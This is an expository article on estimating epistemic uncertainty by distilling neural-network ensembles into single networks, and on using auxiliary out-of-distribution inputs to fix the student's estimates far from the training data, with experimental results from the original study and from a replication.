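# Why single-model uncertainty estimates miss regions far from the training data, and auxiliary out-of-distribution sampling as a remedy

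## How an ensemble's disagreement is compressed into one network

A neural network that classifies images assigns each class a probability, but these probabilities are a poor guide to whether the training data included anything like the image. To estimate that, practitioners often use an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained on the same task, typically with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. The networks' predictions nearly match when the training data are enough to determine the answer and tend to differ when they aren't, so the amount of disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty due to limited training data.

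An ensemble takes more computation than a single network because every prediction requires running every member. Researchers therefore train one network to imitate the ensemble, including how much its members disagree. This network can fail to match the ensemble on inputs far from those it was trained on. One remedy is to also train it on inputs from outside the original training data.

### Noise, ignorance and mutual information

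Aleatoric uncertainty, which some papers call data uncertainty, comes from noise or class overlap in the data, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, or knowledge uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives an example of each. If someone measures a table with a ruler many times, the readings differ, and the next reading will be as noisy as the last. A classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat will do badly on cats, but more cat pictures would help.

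The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the input features. For example, if two bird species look identical in small photographs, the uncertainty about which one is shown is irreducible with those photographs, but larger ones can reduce it. The split is still useful because the two kinds call for different responses. Someone choosing which new examples to label should look where epistemic uncertainty is high, because labelling more examples from a region of pure noise is wasted effort.

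For classification, the usual way to separate the two uses entropy. The entropy of a probability vector $\pi$ over $K$ classes is $H(\pi) = -\sum_c \pi_c \ln \pi_c$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. With the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. If an ensemble of $M$ members predicts $\pi^{(1)}, \dots, \pi^{(M)}$ for some input, then

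$$
\underbrace{\mathcal{I}}_{\text{epistemic}} \;=\; \underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\pi^{(m)}\Big)}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(\pi^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}
$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of ensemble member. It measures how much knowing which member made a prediction would help in guessing the predicted class. If all members make the same prediction, knowing the member doesn't help, and the mutual information is zero.

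Two ensembles of two members show the formula at work, with all entropies in nats.

| Members' predictions | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same in both rows. In the first, the members make fairly confident but contradictory predictions, which gives about 0.37 nats of epistemic uncertainty. In the second, both members assign equal probability to the two classes.

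Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found incoherencies in both entropy terms and questioned whether total uncertainty should split into a sum at all. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) still describes the entropy split as the most widely used one, but lists among its faults that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance. For example, a natural way to represent complete ignorance is to spread the members' predictions evenly over every possible two-class probability vector. The mutual information is then $\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.19$ nats, about half the value for the two contradictory members above. Mutual information is therefore probably best read as a measure of disagreement, which tracks ignorance only as far as ignorance makes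 the members disagree.

### How to score an uncertainty estimate

Researchers have no ground truth for an input's epistemic uncertainty, so they test estimates of it indirectly. They check whether the estimates are higher on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, than on ordinary test inputs. They often train on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and use photographs of house numbers as the OOD set.

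The test flags every input whose uncertainty is above a threshold, then records the share of OOD inputs flagged correctly and the share of in-distribution inputs flagged by mistake. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of one share against the other. The area under this curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one. Perfect separation gives 100% and random guessing gives 50%. If two OOD inputs score 0.37 and 0.30, and two in-distribution inputs score 0.35 and 0.02, then three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 75%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an estimator whose scores are all ten times too large gets the same result.

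### Why ensembles are distilled, and what the average leaves out

Ensembles do well on such tests. Gillis and Trappenberg describe them as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but caution that their lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. The survey also gives the accepted explanation for why ensembles do well. Networks with different random starts settle in different low-error regions of weight space, so they fit the training data about equally well but differ elsewhere. Methods that use less computation and explore only one such region tend to understate epistemic uncertainty.

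An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times the computation, memory and storage of one. In practice, ensembles commonly have five members, and some of the experiments below use 50 or 100. The extra computation may be acceptable during training, which happens once, but inference requires it for every prediction. On a phone or in a car, this can rule the method out.

Distillation moves the expense to the training stage. A teacher, here the ensemble, produces predictions on a set of inputs, and a student, a single network, learns to reproduce them. The inputs and the teacher's predictions on them together form the transfer set. In the oldest and simplest version, mean distillation, the student with prediction $\hat\pi(x)$ learns the ensemble's average by minimising

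$$
\mathrm{KL}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\pi^{(m)}(x)\;\Big\|\;\hat\pi(x)\Big)
$$

averaged over the transfer set. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are equal.

Training one network to match an ensemble's average prediction works well for accuracy. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, trained an ensemble of 100 networks on CIFAR-10. A single network misclassified 8.0% of test images, the ensemble 6.2%, and the network trained on the ensemble's average 6.7%, while needing a hundredth of the ensemble's computation to run.

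Both ensembles in the table above average to (0.5, 0.5), so they give the student the same target. A larger student or longer training cannot help it distinguish disagreement among the members from agreement, because the transfer set no longer contains the difference. The student's entropy approximates the ensemble's total uncertainty. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) treats this entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, but for the first ensemble in the table it would be 0.693 nats, while the aleatoric part is 0.325. Mutual information is the total minus the aleatoric part, so it cannot be computed from the student, which does not give the aleatoric part separately.

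### Distribution distillation step by step

Malinin and colleagues proposed a way to keep the spread of the ensemble members' predictions. They treat the predictions for one input as samples from a distribution over probability vectors, and train the student to output that distribution. They call this ensemble distribution distillation (EnD²) and use EnD for mean distillation.

They chose the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive concentration parameter $\alpha_c$ for each class. Its mean gives class $c$ the probability $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the concentrations. The larger $\alpha_0$ is, the more tightly the probability vectors cluster around the mean. A network with this kind of output is called a Prior Network, which Malinin and Gales had introduced in 2018 for training without a teacher. Evidential models, which learn from labels alone, often have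 the same output format.

To build the transfer set, Malinin and colleagues ran all 100 ensemble members on every original training image and stored the 100 probability vectors separately, whereas mean distillation would have averaged them. They also mixed the uniform distribution into each stored vector with a weight of one ten-thousandth, because the loss contains logarithms and a probability rounded to zero would break it. The student then trained on randomly flipped, shifted and rotated copies of the images, with the stored vectors as targets instead of the true labels.

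The student's architecture barely changes. An ordinary classifier ends in one raw score, or logit, $z_c$ per class. The student sets $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, and the mean prediction then becomes

$$
\hat\pi_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},
$$

which is the softmax formula that classifiers use anyway. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves this prediction unchanged. In an ordinary classifier that constant therefore has no meaning; in the student it multiplies every concentration, and so it encodes how far the ensemble's members agree. This is how the extra information fits into a network with no extra outputs.

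Training then maximises the likelihood of the stored vectors under the student's Dirichlet. For $N$ inputs the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ln\Gamma\big(\alpha_0^{(i)}\big) - \sum_{c=1}^{K}\ln\Gamma\big(\alpha_c^{(i)}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\big(\alpha_c^{(i)}-1\big)\ln\pi_c^{(im)}\Big]
$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-integers, and $\pi_c^{(im)}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives class $c$ on input $i$. The last term is the only one in which the ensemble appears. It rewards a high concentration on classes to which the members give high probability, and penalises it on classes where their log-probabilities are very negative. The first two terms are the logarithm of the Dirichlet's normalising constant, which keeps the total probability at one. They prevent the student from lowering the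 loss by assigning high density everywhere at once.

How the spread enters is easiest to see at the optimum. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha_c$ to zero gives

$$
\psi(\alpha_c) - \psi(\alpha_0) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ln\pi_c^{(m)},
$$

with $\psi$ the digamma function, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. The left side is the average log-probability of class $c$ under the Dirichlet, and the right side is the members' average log-probability. Averaging logarithms is different from taking the logarithm of an average, and the gap widens with disagreement. For the two members that agree on (0.5, 0.5), the average log-probability of either class is −0.693. For the contradictory pair it is −1.204. The targets of mean distillation were identical; these are not.

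Solving the equation for the contradictory pair gives concentrations of about 0.65 for each class, a Dirichlet with most of its density piled up near the two extremes. For the agreeing pair the best concentrations grow without limit, which means no spread at all. (In practice the other inputs and the limits of training keep them finite.)

Without modification, this training fails to get started on image data. A trained ensemble usually puts nearly all its probability on one class for the images it learned from, while a freshly initialised student produces a Dirichlet centred on the uniform prediction, with little density near certainty. The two distributions hardly overlap, so gradient descent has trouble fitting the student to the ensemble. Malinin and colleagues therefore divide the logits of both the ensemble members and the student by a temperature $T$. At $T = 10$, a prediction of (0.99,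 0.01) softens to about (0.61, 0.39), which is well inside the region where the untrained student already has density. They hold the temperature at 10 for the first half of the learning-rate cycle, lower it linearly to 1 over the second half, and then continue training at 1. On CIFAR-10, each of these three stages takes 30 of the 90 epochs (passes through the data).

In their tests, the initial temperature had to be at least 5, and raising it to 10 or 20 brought no significant further gain. An ensemble of twenty members made a better teacher than one of five, but they found no conclusive benefit beyond twenty. The ensemble of 100 was therefore larger than the method needs, at least with a Dirichlet student.

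After training, one pass through the student gives everything. The entropy of the mean prediction is the total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the expected entropy of a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet, and it has a closed form:

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi)\big] = -\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_c+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\big)
$$

The difference of the two is the mutual information. No sampling is involved, which is much of the Dirichlet's appeal.

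The student can only output a Dirichlet, which may not match the shape of the ensemble's predictions. For the contradictory pair, even a perfectly trained student gives an aleatoric part of 0.43 nats and an epistemic part of 0.26, against the ensemble's 0.33 and 0.37. The total is right, but the split is wrong because a Dirichlet cannot form two tight clusters at 0.1 and 0.9. The error can also go the other way. On OOD images, Malinin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 student gave higher uncertainties than the ensemble did. They suspected that real ensembles' predictions form shapes a Dirichlet cannot match, such as several clusters or a crescent, and that maximum likelihood makes the student's distribution too broad. The distribution student was also slightly less accurate than the student trained on the ensemble's average, misclassifying 7.3% of CIFAR-10 test images against 6.7%, perhaps because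 the same network has two things to learn.

### Many classes

The same loss stops working when the number of classes is large. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, traced the problem to its gradients. They consider an untrained student with every concentration equal to 1, and a target that gives one class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the remainder equally among the others. With 1,000 classes, each of the 999 improbable ones has a probability of about one ten-millionth, whose logarithm is about −16. The gradient then has magnitude 7.5 for the probable class's logit and 8.6 for each improbable class's logit, so the improbable classes' combined gradient is more than a thousand times as large. Under the cross-entropy loss of mean distillation, the gradient for the probable class exactly balances all the others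 combined. Training with the Dirichlet loss therefore focuses on fitting tiny differences among probabilities that hardly matter.

Their repair has two parts. First they summarise the members' predictions in a single proxy Dirichlet, whose mean is the ensemble average $\hat\pi$ and whose total concentration comes from an approximate formula:

$$
\hat\beta_0 = \frac{K-1}{2\sum_{k}\hat\pi_k\big(\ln\hat\pi_k-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ln\pi_k^{(m)}\big)}
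$$

The denominator contains the gap between the logarithm of the average and the average of the logarithms, now weighted by $\hat\pi_k$ so that improbable classes contribute little. More disagreement increases this gap, which lowers the total concentration and widens the Dirichlet. The student is then trained by minimising the KL divergence from the student to this proxy, with 1 added to every concentration in both distributions for stability. This direction keeps the weight on the probable classes, whereas the divergence from the proxy to the student has the same gradient problem as the likelihood.

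On the three tasks they tried, training did not begin to converge with the original loss, but it did with the new one. They used the new loss to distill ten networks trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The student reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for a single network and 79.0% for the ensemble. As an OOD detector it came close to the ensemble on most test sets, but not on photographs from classes absent from ImageNet. There, the student's epistemic uncertainty scored an AUROC of 53.2%, little better than chance, against 61.2% for the ensemble. For English–German translation, with a vocabulary of 40,000 word pieces, the student's quality was also between that of a single model and the ensemble. In speech recognition, with 5,000 word pieces, the student's word error rate was 7.1%, higher than the 6.1% of a single model, which the researchers attributed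 to too little training.

### One head per member

A different design avoids choosing a distribution. Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, gave the student a shared body and as many small output branches, or heads, as the ensemble has members. Head $m$ learns to reproduce member $m$, and the loss is

$$
\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(m)}(x)\;\big\|\;\hat\pi^{(m)}(x)\big).
$$

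Whereas mean distillation matches the student to the ensemble's average prediction, this loss averages the divergences between each head and its own ensemble member, which preserves the individual predictions. The mutual information can then be computed from the heads just as it would be from the ensemble. In the first phase of training, a single head learns the ensemble's average. In the second, every head starts as a copy of that one and learns to match its own member. Without this initialization, the student sometimes failed to converge.

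Tran and colleagues compared Hydra with the Dirichlet student by the average absolute gap between each student's epistemic uncertainty and that of a 50-member ensemble. On rotated handwritten digits, Hydra was much closer to the ensemble (0.05 against 0.29). On pictures of clothing, shown to networks that had learned only digits, the Dirichlet student did better (0.16 against 0.27), though results varied widely between runs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two students were close, and neither copied the ensemble well on house numbers, with gaps of 0.36 and 0.39. These mixed results support multi-headed students such as Hydra less strongly than later summaries suggest. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, write that Dirichlet students do worse than those that copy members one by one, partly because the Dirichlet's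 parameters are unstable to learn, and report the same ordering in their own experiments. They instead fit a Gaussian process to the members, from which a user can draw as many simulated members as needed.

Using multiple heads also gives up some of the computational savings of distillation. Ryabinin and colleagues object that a multi-headed student models each member in unnecessary detail, and that the heads must split off early to get good results, which makes the network large. Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022), in *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, allow fewer heads than members to save computation. They found that the per-head loss alone did not make the heads diverse in a single training session, so they added a penalty on similarity between the heads' weights.

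### Regression, and inputs beyond the data

When the output is a number, each member typically predicts a mean and a variance. Variance then replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. If two members predict means of 2 and 4, each with variance 1, both parts equal 1 and the total is 2.

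The Dirichlet does not apply here, since it describes class probabilities. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, generalised the idea. Let $z_m(x)$ stand for whatever member $m$ outputs: a mean and a variance, a probability vector, or raw logits. The student outputs the parameters $g(x)$ of a distribution $v$ over such outputs, and its loss is

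$$
-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ln v\big(z_m(x);\,g(x)\big)
$$

averaged over the inputs. With probability vectors and a Dirichlet for $v$, this is the loss of Malinin and colleagues. For regression, Lindqvist and colleagues use a normal distribution over the members' outputs. For classification they put a normal distribution over the logits, which might also make the temperature schedule unnecessary, though they leave that question open. Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020), in *Regression Prior Networks*, chose the Normal-Wishart distribution instead, a standard distribution over the mean and precision (inverse variance) of a normal.

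Lindqvist and colleagues tested their student network on five standard regression datasets. Its prediction error was close to that of its ten-member ensemble, equal on one dataset and higher on four. Its predictive distributions fitted the test data less well than the ensemble's on all five.

In their demonstration on artificial data, the ten ensemble members trained on 1,000 points from a noisy sine curve, with $x$ between −3 and 3. The student reproduced the ensemble's behaviour across the wider range from −5 to 5, including the growth of epistemic uncertainty outside the data. But it had trained on inputs drawn evenly from that whole wider range, so about two fifths of them lay outside the range of the members' data. This is possible because the loss contains only the members' outputs, which can be computed for any input, labelled or not.

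Such points are auxiliary inputs, which come from outside the training data and are added to the set used to train an uncertainty estimator. The basic recipe of Malinin and colleagues has no auxiliary inputs in its transfer set, so the loss compares the student with the ensemble only on the training inputs.

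## The first experiments with auxiliary inputs

Malinin and colleagues tried auxiliary inputs in their 2019 paper introducing distribution distillation. They began with points in a plane, where one can map the uncertainty at every position.

### Three spirals and a ring

The artificial data form three spiral arms around a common centre, one arm per class. The noise grows towards the outside, and neighbouring arms overlap in places, making the class ambiguous there. Malinin and colleagues drew 1,000 points per class and trained 100 networks on them from different random starting weights. The student then learned from the ensemble's predictions at the training points.

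Near the spirals, the student's maps resembled the ensemble's. The student predicted high aleatoric uncertainty where the arms overlap and correctly separated it from epistemic uncertainty. Further out, its map of epistemic uncertainty had dark holes, where it predicted low values far from any training point. Its training had not constrained its output in these areas.

To fill the holes, Malinin and colleagues sampled points from a thick ring around the spirals, well away from the data. They ran the ensemble on each point and added the points and predictions to the transfer set. The student they trained on the enlarged set did not have the holes, and its maps also resembled the ensemble's far from the data.

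Adding auxiliary inputs reduced accuracy only slightly. The distribution student's test error rose from 12.47% to 12.50%, or about one more error on 3,000 test points. Mean distillation's error rose from 12.39% to 12.41%. The ensemble's error was 12.37%, and its members averaged 13.21%.

The evidence for the repair is visual, and the paper gives no number for how closely the student's uncertainty map matches the ensemble's. The maps also lack a common colour scale, so they show where each model's uncertainty is high or low but make the levels hard to compare. The setting is also about as favourable as possible, because the data is two-dimensional. A ring can enclose it, so an input moving away from the spirals in any direction has to cross the ring, and 1,000 points cover the ring fairly densely. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and no practical sample could surround a set of such images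 this way.

### Image datasets as auxiliary inputs

For images, Malinin and colleagues replaced the ring with a second dataset. They distilled ensembles for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (50,000 training photographs in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet (100,000 in 200 classes). The auxiliary inputs were the CIFAR-100 training images for CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 training images for the other two tasks. This doubled the transfer set for the two CIFAR tasks and enlarged it by half for TinyImageNet.

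The ensemble labelled the auxiliary images in the same way as the training images, and the loss did not distinguish between them. The student therefore received no information about which images were meant to be out-of-distribution. If the ensemble's members agreed on an auxiliary image, the student learned to predict agreement.

Each ensemble had 100 members. All the networks, including the students, were variants of VGG-16, a convolutional design already dated in 2019. Malinin and colleagues chose it over newer designs to keep the setting clean and simple. They tested on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, and on the test images of TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100.

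The AUROC figures below use epistemic uncertainty as the score. The ranges are two standard deviations across repeated trainings of the student. Each task had only one ensemble, so the ranges don't include variation between teachers.

| Task | Auxiliary inputs | OOD test set | Student without auxiliary inputs | Student with auxiliary inputs | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 93.8 ± 0.7 | 94.4 |
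| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 88.8 ± 1.6 | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 83.8 ± 0.9 | 86.5 ± 0.5 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 77.2 ± 1.5 | 80.5 ± 1.1 | 81.7 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 70.4 ± 1.3 | 70.3 ± 0.4 | 69.3 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.7 ± 0.5 | 75.3 ± 0.7 | 78.8 |

The auxiliary inputs raised all four scores on the two CIFAR tasks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. They closed between 59% and 73% of the gap between student and ensemble, which is probably the more informative measure. The ranges overlap for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, so that gain is less certain than the other three.

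The auxiliary inputs did not help on TinyImageNet. Against LSUN there was no gap to close, because the student without auxiliary inputs already scored slightly higher than its teacher. Against CIFAR-100 the student trailed by 2.1 points, and adding auxiliary inputs widened the gap to 3.5. This is surprising, since the auxiliary images came from CIFAR-10 and look much like the CIFAR-100 test images. A Prior Network trained to give those same CIFAR-10 images a flat Dirichlet separated the test images perfectly, so the auxiliary images contained a usable signal. The ensemble's predictions on them may not have conveyed that signal, since the ensemble itself reached only 78.8.

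Total uncertainty gave similar results. On the CIFAR tasks the student's AUROC rose by 2.7 to 3.3 points, and on TinyImageNet it fell by less than one. On CIFAR-10 against LSUN, total uncertainty gained more than epistemic uncertainty and ended higher, at 94.4 compared with 93.8, so the benefit there was not specific to the student's estimate of disagreement. Malinin and colleagues note that these photographs have little aleatoric uncertainty, so the two scores should be nearly equal. They expect the distinction to matter more on noisier tasks. On CIFAR-100 against LSUN, the epistemic score remained higher, at 86.5 compared with 83.6.

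The auxiliary inputs again had little effect on accuracy. The distribution student's error went from 7.3% to 6.9% on CIFAR-10, from 27.9% to 28.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.6% to 37.3% on TinyImageNet. Calibration got somewhat worse on two tasks. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 4.9 to 5.6 on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 7.2 on TinyImageNet. Malinin and colleagues note that auxiliary inputs would not be expected to improve calibration on ordinary test images, and suspect that it got worse because the Dirichlet fits the ensemble's predictions poorly.

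### Mean distillation gained on one task

A student trained only on the ensemble's average prediction can't reproduce the ensemble's disagreement, but it can still learn where that average is uncertain. Such a student had the largest gain in the experiment. On CIFAR-100 against LSUN, auxiliary inputs raised its AUROC from total uncertainty from 73.8 to 80.6, compared with 75.6 for a single ordinary network and 82.4 for the ensemble. Against TinyImageNet, its AUROC rose from 68.5 to 74.2. Its calibration error fell from 8.2 to 1.9.

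Auxiliary inputs did not help on CIFAR-10. The mean-distilled student's score fell from 89.0 to 88.6 against LSUN and from 86.9 to 86.5 against TinyImageNet, and all four scores were below those of a single ordinary network. When the models were trained on TinyImageNet, the student's scores changed by at most 0.1. Malinin and colleagues also compared histograms of total uncertainty. The mean-distilled students matched the ensemble on in-distribution images but understated its uncertainty on OOD images, except that the CIFAR-100 student trained with auxiliary inputs matched it on both.

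Malinin and colleagues called mean distillation's poor result on CIFAR-10 curious and noted that it disagreed with earlier work on the method, though that work used different datasets and set-ups. The result is a large part of the evidence for their conclusion that information about the ensemble's diversity is important for good OOD detection.

### The replication

Liiv, Lennelöv and Norén (2021), in *[Re] A Reproduction of Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, rebuilt the method from the paper's description in a different software framework and published the results in ReScience C, a journal for replications. They repeated the spirals and CIFAR-10 tasks, the latter with CIFAR-100 as the auxiliary set and LSUN as the OOD test set, but lacked the computing resources for the other two image tasks.

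| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against LSUN | Original (2019) | Replication (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, total uncertainty | 91.3 | 86.6 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 94.5 | 90.0 |
| Ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 94.4 | 89.3 |
| Distribution student, epistemic, without → with auxiliary inputs | 92.2 → 93.8 | 84.7 → 88.1 |
| Distribution student, total, without → with | 91.5 → 94.4 | 88.3 → 90.2 |
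| Mean-distilled student, total, without → with | 89.0 → 88.6 | 89.9 → 90.6 |

The central effect held up. The distribution student's epistemic score gained 3.4 points, about twice the original gain, from a lower starting point. In both studies the auxiliary inputs closed about 73% of the gap to the ensemble. (The match is so close that some of it must be luck.)

In the replication, mean distillation gave quite different results. Without auxiliary inputs, the mean-distilled student nearly matched the ensemble, and it scored at least as well as the distribution student in both conditions. This weakens the claim that a student needs the members' spread to detect LSUN images, at least on this task. Liiv and colleagues could not explain the difference and think it needs more work. They point out that Malinin and colleagues had themselves found it odd for a distilled student to score below a single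 network.

Their networks were also less accurate, with a single network misclassifying 9.9% of CIFAR-10 test images, against 8.0% in the original. They suspect the difference comes from details missing from the paper, such as the exact changes to VGG-16 and the limits of the learning-rate cycle. Unlike in the original, adding auxiliary inputs made the students less accurate. The mean-distilled student's error rose from 8.7% to 9.9%, and the distribution student's rose from 9.9% to 10.2%, slightly worse than a single network. Practitioners who adopt the method for both accuracy and uncertainty should therefore check both.

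Liiv and colleagues also trained an ensemble on three CIFAR-10 classes (deer, horses and dogs) and plotted its members' individual predictions for pictures of other things. The members agreed to a surprising extent. Where the ensemble was uncertain, the individual predictions were usually uncertain in the same way, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Liiv and colleagues suggest that the members may not be diverse enough for their disagreement to be a useful measure. If they are right, auxiliary images of this kind carry less information about epistemic uncertainty than the ring did.

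They confirmed the main finding on the spirals. Without the ring, the student failed to reproduce the ensemble's uncertainty away from the data, but with 1,000 ring points it reproduced that uncertainty fairly well. Their maps use a fixed colour scale, which makes this a better comparison than the original. A ring of only 20 points gave a worse approximation.

But training with the ring was unreliable. At a temperature of 1, which Liiv and colleagues took to be the original setting for the spirals, training diverged for many random initializations, mainly for the distribution student with auxiliary inputs. They trained each model 20 times and discarded runs with a test error above 10%. Starting at a temperature of 2.5 and gradually lowering it to 1 produced maps similar to those from runs that converged at 1. Keeping the temperature at 2.5 throughout did not reproduce the ensemble's uncertainty.

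### Other explanations for the gains

The students with and without auxiliary inputs differed in more than whether they had seen foreign images. On the CIFAR tasks, the students with auxiliary inputs had twice as many images and trained for the same number of epochs, so they presumably made twice as many weight updates. Malinin and colleagues did not run the control that would settle whether this mattered, in which the ensemble labels the same number of new CIFAR-10-like images and the students train on those instead. These images would also have been new to the ensemble, whose members tend to disagree less on images they trained on than on fresh ones. The drop in the distribution student's CIFAR-10 error is at least a hint that extra data helped in a general way.

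Each task also had only one auxiliary set. The experiment can't show whether TinyImageNet's lack of any gain came from the dataset, the choice of CIFAR-10 as its auxiliary set, or the smaller proportion of auxiliary images. One possible factor is that the two datasets overlap. *OpenOOD* (2022) reports that 1,207 of TinyImageNet's 10,000 test images belong to CIFAR-10 classes, which suggests that about an eighth of its training images do too. For those classes, the auxiliary set was more like additional training data.

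The same overlaps affect the OOD tests. *OpenOOD* excludes those 1,207 images when the training set is CIFAR-10, and 2,502 when it is CIFAR-100, because their content matches classes the network has learned. Malinin and colleagues describe no such exclusion. If they used the full test set, up to a quarter of the images labeled OOD in one of their tests matched learned classes, and a detector would have been penalized for correctly treating them as in-distribution.

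The auxiliary images may also have given the student practice on the test. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) traced the classes of TinyImageNet through a dictionary of word meanings and found that 42 of the 200 fall under a CIFAR-100 class, as school buses fall under buses. A CIFAR-10 student with CIFAR-100 as its auxiliary set had therefore already trained on buses when it was tested on flagging them in TinyImageNet. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are similar even where their classes differ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) classes both as "near" to CIFAR-10, since all three show specific objects, and counts scene photographs among the "far" sets, which are easier to detect.

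LSUN provides a partial check, because it consists of scenes and shares no classes with CIFAR-100. If the gains came mainly from resemblance to the auxiliary images, they should be much smaller on LSUN than on TinyImageNet. For CIFAR-10 they were nearly the same, at 1.6 points on LSUN and 1.8 on TinyImageNet. For CIFAR-100 they were 2.7 and 3.3. So shared classes can account for only a modest part of the improvement. Subtler similarities could still contribute, since LSUN images are also photographs and are shrunk to the same 32 by 32 pixels.

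### Other architectures

All these results, including the replication, come from VGG-16. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reran the 2019 recipe on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of five, using its temperature schedule but no auxiliary inputs. With VGG-16, the student detected photographs of house numbers about as well as the ensemble did, with an AUROC from epistemic uncertainty of 90.9 against 90.0. With ResNet-50, a newer design that they started from pre-trained weights, the student's accuracy fell to 80.4%, against 91.6% for a single network, and its AUROC averaged 86.8, against 89.5 for the ensemble. Both the student's accuracy and its AUROC varied widely over the 15 runs. The larger gap with ResNet-50 leaves more room for auxiliary inputs to help, but they may not help a student that learns the classes poorly.

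The best uncertainty measure for the teacher can also depend on its architecture. At the end of their paper, Malinin and colleagues report results for ensembles of WRN-28-10, a wide residual network that is much more accurate than VGG-16, though they distilled no students from these ensembles. For CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, the VGG-16 ensemble scored 76.6 with total uncertainty and 81.7 with epistemic uncertainty, which measures disagreement among the ensemble's members. The WRN-28-10 ensemble scored 87.0 with total uncertainty but only 81.8 with epistemic uncertainty, while a single WRN-28-10 scored 83.9 using its entropy. Even a student that perfectly copied this ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, both near the training data and far from it, would therefore detect the TinyImageNet images less well than a single WRN-28-10.

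## Why the compressed estimate goes wrong far from the data

In the spiral experiment, the student's epistemic uncertainty was low in regions far from the data where the ensemble's members disagreed. One reason is that the distillation loss is computed only on the transfer set. The way common networks extrapolate and the members' tendency to agree on inputs they trained on both make this worse. On photographs, however, the same kind of student was more uncertain than the ensemble.

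### The loss covers only the transfer set

If two students give the same outputs on the transfer set, they have exactly the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

A small example shows how much the student's output can vary far from the transfer set without affecting the loss. Suppose each input is a single number $x$, every transfer input lies below 3, and there are two classes. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output $\max(0, u)$ for an input $u$. With one such unit, a student can add the term $c\,\max(0, x-3)$ to both of its logits. The term is zero on the whole transfer set, so the loss does not depend on $c$. Because the term shifts both logits equally, it never changes the student's average prediction, but it multiplies the Dirichlet concentrations by $e^{c(x-3)}$ when $x$ is above 3. If the concentrations at $x = 5$ would otherwise be 5 and 5, the results are as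 follows.

| $c$ | Concentrations at $x=5$ | Epistemic uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9 and 36.9 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 5 and 5 | 0.048 |
| −1 | 0.68 and 0.68 | 0.254 |

These three students have the same loss and accuracy, but their epistemic uncertainty at $x = 5$ differs by a factor of more than 30. Testing them on a validation set drawn from the training distribution would not reveal this difference either.

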